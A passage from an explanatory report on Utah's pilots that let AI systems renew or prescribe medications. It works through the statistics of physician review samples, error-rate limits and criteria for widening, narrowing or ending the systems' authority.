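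There is little direct evidence about patients. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Where physicians and the AI had disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

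The office had no robust evidence of benefit either, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases, after safety was better established. That order is understandable but awkward, because a small risk may be acceptable only if the service supplies medicine to many people who would otherwise go without it. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients do not take medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

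### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of this happening is (1 − r)^250. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − r)^250 = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) = 0.012

So the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 1.2% of renewals. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of reviews, here 3 / 250. If the next 1,000 reviews also found no serious errors, the limit would fall to 3 / 1,250, or 0.24%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reviews without a serious error.

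The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit after 250 reviews is 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that later renewals resemble the reviewed ones, which would be false if patients with simple needs signed up first.

With about 190 drugs, 250 reviews average little more than one per drug. The first 250 could be mostly for blood pressure pills and include no clot-preventing drugs. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 renewals of its own. This is a clear improvement, but a group may still contain drugs with very different risks. If a group's reviews are spread evenly over 20 drugs, each drug gets about 12. Even if those 12 reviews found no errors, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as 22%.

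### How long a sample might miss an error

In phase 3, physicians would check at most 10% of renewals. Suppose the service renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 2,000, such as renewing a drug that a hospital has stopped. That is one error every two months. A 10% sample would include its first error after 20 months on average, and would have to run for five years to have a 95% chance of including one. With a 5% sample, the lowest the agreement allows, both periods double.

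A busier service would find its first error sooner, but just as many patients would have been exposed by then. With a 10% sample, physicians see one in ten errors on average.

Physicians would find serious errors sooner by reviewing the renewals most likely to contain them. Suppose the office can identify a tenth of renewals that contains 80% of the serious errors, perhaps those for clot-preventing drugs and for patients with several illnesses. If physicians spent the same 100 reviews a month on this group, they would find the first error after two and a half months on average. They should still check some of the other renewals at random, in case the office is wrong about where the errors are.

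Some harm will not be visible in the renewal itself. Doctronic has to report bad outcomes it learns of, but an emergency department that treats a patient for bleeding may not know that an AI renewed the drug. With patients' consent, the state could look for these cases by matching renewals with later hospital visits and deaths. This would also begin to provide evidence about patients' health, instead of only about whether the AI and doctors agree.

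### Where the pilots stood in December 2026

Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase 1. Moving to phase 2 requires enough renewals and the state's approval. The state does not appear to have announced a move since then, or to have published results from the independent evaluation. The agreement's 12 months ended in October. The office can extend it, but seems not to have said publicly whether it has. If not, the waiver that allows the AI to renew prescriptions has lapsed.

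The state has also given other systems different kinds of authority. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla Health and August AI, and reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

In Nolla's acne pilot, an AI can diagnose a patient and write a first prescription. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported the pilot's authorisation on 6 October and noted that doctors must still review every case. A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal, because no clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has no history of tolerating it. The state has compensated by limiting the possible harm. The AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels for adults, and it cannot treat severe acne or anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

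The rules for Nolla are also more exact than those Doctronic started with. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. To advance, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases without missing a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to hand over the case. Physicians then review its decisions weekly, and later check at least 10% each month. A severe adverse event at any stage returns every case to physician review. Counting missed hard stops separately is sensible, because a 95% agreement requirement alone would allow the AI to miss several pregnancies in a few hundred cases.

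### When to widen, narrow or end the system's authority

Before physicians stop checking renewals in advance, the state should decide what error rate it would accept. Suppose, as in the worked example, that a renewal is worth 5 points to a patient who would otherwise run out of the drug, and a serious error causes 1,000 points of harm. The service is worthwhile only if serious errors occur in fewer than 0.5% of renewals. After 250 reviews without an error, the rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which would mean an average of 12 points of harm per renewal. It would take about 600 error-free reviews to bring that upper limit down to 0.5%. Under the original plan, Doctronic would have reached 600 reviews partway through phase 2, and the last 350 of those renewals would have gone to pharmacies before a physician checked them.

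If the patient would otherwise have got a renewal from a physician, the AI's error rate should be compared with the physician's, which nobody has measured for these drugs. A randomised trial could measure both. Researchers would assign consenting patients to renewal by either the AI or an ordinary physician, then count days without medicine, emergency visits and deaths over the following year. For a good chance of detecting a rise in serious events from 1% to 2%, the trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group, which is realistic for a service meant for a whole state.

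The case for widening the system's authority over a group of drugs would be good if:

- independent physicians, judging each case before they see the AI's answer and with access to the full record, found no missed hard stops and an error rate below the limit;
- those physicians caught most of the faults that the state had deliberately added to test them;
- patients using the AI missed less medicine than similar patients and had no more serious events.

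Good results with one group of drugs should not widen the system's authority over another. Success with allergy tablets is little evidence that the system can safely renew prescriptions for drugs that can cause bleeding.

The state should narrow the system's authority when problems cluster in one drug or one kind of patient, as it did by removing flecainide. It should also restore some review when the software is updated. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Doctronic could run each new version on stored requests and have physicians check every decision that differs from the old one.

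A single serious event is a good reason to return to full review while somebody investigates, but not always a reason to end the pilot, because physicians also make serious errors. If the true rate were the acceptable 0.5%, 1,000 renewals would lead to about five serious events on average, and to ten or more only about 3% of the time. Ten or more would therefore be strong evidence that the true rate was too high. The state should set such a limit before it sees the results.

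Other findings could justify ending the pilot regardless of the number of errors. If Doctronic withheld reports of harm, nobody could rely on the rest of its data. If a fair comparison showed that patients got their medicine no sooner and no more reliably than before, they would be taking the risk without any benefit. The agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

The state also needs a plan for switching the system off, because some patients will be relying on it for their next supply. Suddenly stopping a drug that prevents clots could do a patient more harm than renewing it once more. The state should have physicians ready beforehand to take over open requests, starting with the drugs that are most dangerous to stop. If no physician is available in time, a pharmacist could cover the gap with a 30-day emergency refill.
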